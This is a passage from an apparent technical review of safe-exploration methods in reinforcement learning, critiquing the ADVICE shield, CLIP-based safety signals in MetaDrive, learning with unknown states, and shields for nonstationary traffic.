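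The first step is unsafe exploration. In the main experiments, a collision counts as catastrophic damage and ends the episode, so each unsafe example requires a crash. If 30% of 1,000 unshielded episodes ended this way, a robot would crash 300 times. Bethell and colleagues report that 500 to 1,000 episodes can be enough, compared with about 10,000 for an earlier method, but even 50 crashes would be too many for an expensive machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) has the same limitation, because its unsafe states must either be known in advance or come from initial exploration.

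On simulated navigation tasks with five runs per method, the ADVICE shield had about half as many safety violations as competing methods. It finished with fewer than even a Lagrangian method that penalised violations from the first episode. A shield trained on one task also cut violations by more than half on a similar one. Engineers could therefore collect the crashes in simulation first, provided the simulator includes the relevant hazards.

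The theory behind ADVICE limits the probability of a wrong classification to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where *m* is the separation between safe and unsafe points and σ is the size of the noise in their positions. If *m* is three times σ, the limit is about 1.1%, which allows around 11 wrong classifications in an episode of 1,000 steps. This bound describes errors caused by noise. It doesn't cover a new kind of hazard that the network happens to place among the safe points.

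ADVICE also adjusts *K* between 3 and 5 after each episode. It compares the share of recent episodes that ended in a violation with μ, the share over the last 25 episodes, and changes *K* if they differ by more than $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. A lower *K* is meant to give the agent more freedom when it behaves safely. As published, though, the rule can lower *K* only if μ is above one half, because otherwise the recent share would have to be negative. The shield therefore tends to become stricter and stay that way, which is safer than becoming too lenient.

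A more serious problem arises when no action looks safe. ADVICE lets the original action through, although this is when the agent most needs a fallback. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) switches to a default policy instead, but that helps only if the default is safe in that situation. A shield could also block everything unfamiliar, but this would prohibit exploration during training, so *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) does it only after training.

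ADVICE needs an environment that ends the episode when something bad happens, so someone has to decide which events those are, even though Bethell and colleagues say the method needs no scenario-specific definition of safety. Crushing a fossil, for example, doesn't end a rover's drive. If the rover reaches its goal on the same step, ADVICE labels the action safe.

### Warnings from a pretrained model

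A model trained on images and text from many sources may recognise a dangerous scene before the agent has had an accident. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. They gave it descriptions of good driving and of bad driving, such as a race car about to hit a barrier, and used its scores to train driving agents in simulation.

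The scores affected training in two ways. A good match with the positive descriptions added a small bonus to the reward, and the average match with the negative descriptions helped set the Lagrange multiplier, which determines how heavily cost is penalized. Neither changed the recorded collision cost. The researchers compared the final policies with those from ordinary PPOLag in the driving simulator MetaDrive. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget.

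| MetaDrive setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

The Hard setting has the densest traffic and the largest map, so the improvement there is encouraging, but passivity may explain part of it. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. Excluding these episodes gives catastrophe rates of about 27% with CLIP and 33% without it, which shrinks the gap from 12 points to 6. This correction is rough because it removes episodes partly based on their outcome.

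The size of the effect is also uncertain. Two sets of runs with effectively the same CLIP settings differed by about 7 to 8 points in each MetaDrive setting. The increase on Easy is based on only three runs per method, too few for an exact test to establish it. Tetteh and Fleming haven't found the cause of the increase.

CLIP also showed no sign of anticipating collisions. In a different simulator, a race track with barriers, none of its scores rose between 40 steps and 1 step before contact. The algorithm averaged the negative score over a training epoch of 20,000 steps before using it, which would have hidden even a perfect warning about one approaching crash. The score's effect was equivalent to tightening the budget of 25 by about 0.001.

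A better model could still help, and the researchers didn't measure advance warning in MetaDrive itself. But they also didn't test for hazards missing from the cost function. They evaluated finished policies by their collisions, which the cost function already records. People wrote the descriptions by hand, so the descriptions would include a rover about to crush a fossil only if someone had thought of fossils.

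### Adding new states to the model

Some hazards are missing from the cost function because the agent doesn't know that some states exist. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent that starts with an incomplete list of states. When it reaches a state outside the list, it adds the state and sets its initial value to the average of the values it has learned for known states. The agent then keeps learning with an optimistic algorithm.

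They prove that, with high probability, the agent's regret over *T* episodes is at most about

$$\sqrt{H^3SAT}+H^4SA+H^2S\sqrt T,$$

where *H* is the episode length, *S* the number of states and *A* the number of actions. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, almost as fast as for an agent that knows the full list from the start.

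This is a good result about learning, but it doesn't show that the first visit to a new state is safe. Suppose the agent learns for a million episodes of 100 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. If a new state destroys the robot and the agent gets no more reward in that episode, it loses at most 100, which adds at most 0.0001 to the average regret per episode. In the model, the next episode then starts from the usual state, as if the robot were still intact.

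They also prove that, with high probability, the agent will discover every state within $\sqrt T$ episodes. In the example, it would visit every state, including the fatal ones, in the first 1,000 episodes. The proof assumes that every action has some minimum probability of leading to any given state. With a failure probability δ of 0.05, that minimum is about 0.004% per step. Under this assumption, no policy could avoid the fatal states, not even one that always chose the most cautious action.

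Zhu and colleagues also assume a "homeland condition", which means that unknown states are probably no more valuable than the average known state. They use it to keep the agent's estimates optimistic, because if new states can't be better than average, the average is a safe upper estimate of their value. But the condition sets no lower limit on how bad new states can be. A more cautious designer might want to start new states at half the average, but the paper shows that any fraction below 1 can break the property that the proof needs.

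For safe exploration, the useful part of this model is probably that the agent detects when a state is new. It could then stop or ask a mentor, but only after entering that state.

### When familiar conditions change

A policy can also meet new hazards in familiar places when the environment changes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, argues that such a change can cause a burst of violations. The agent keeps acting on what it learned under the old conditions, and the harm may be done before it adapts. A long-run average can hide such a burst, just as it can hide high costs early in training.

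Tomashevskiy's method tries to act before the change. It summarises recent experience as a list of numbers, predicts how this list will change in the near future, and calls the size of the predicted change *A*. It compares *A* with *C*, an estimate of the largest change from which the agent can recover in time. If the ratio ρ = *A*/*C* is above 1, a shield lowers the highest risk it will accept from $\tau_0$ to

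$$\tau=\tau_0-\lambda\,(\rho-1).$$

If $\tau_0$ = 0.3, λ = 0.2 and the predicted change is 1.5 times the largest the agent can handle, the limit falls to 0.2.

He tested this on a simulated motorway merge with ten random seeds, where traffic switched between regimes that differed in density, speed and aggression. The method reduced violations mainly in the short periods around a switch, which supports the argument about bursts. However, the traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so a regime lasted only two steps on average. Real traffic changes much more slowly, so an agent would have more time to adapt, but also more time to cause harm before it adapted.

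The estimate of *C* is also least reliable when the agent most needs it. It is based on changes in earlier training from which the agent recovered, and it leaves out changes of the same size from which it didn't. If the agent recovered from only one large change in ten, that one recovery could still raise *C*. A new regime may not resemble any earlier one, and the method can't prepare for a change it fails to predict.

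A shield that calculates risk from collisions, gaps between vehicles and the time left before a collision accounts only for the harms its designer chose. New conditions can make such a list incomplete. For example, a warehouse robot's cost function may record every collision with a shelf and be adequate until visitors arrive. If it assigns no cost to driving fast past a child, adapting quickly to the new conditions won't add one.
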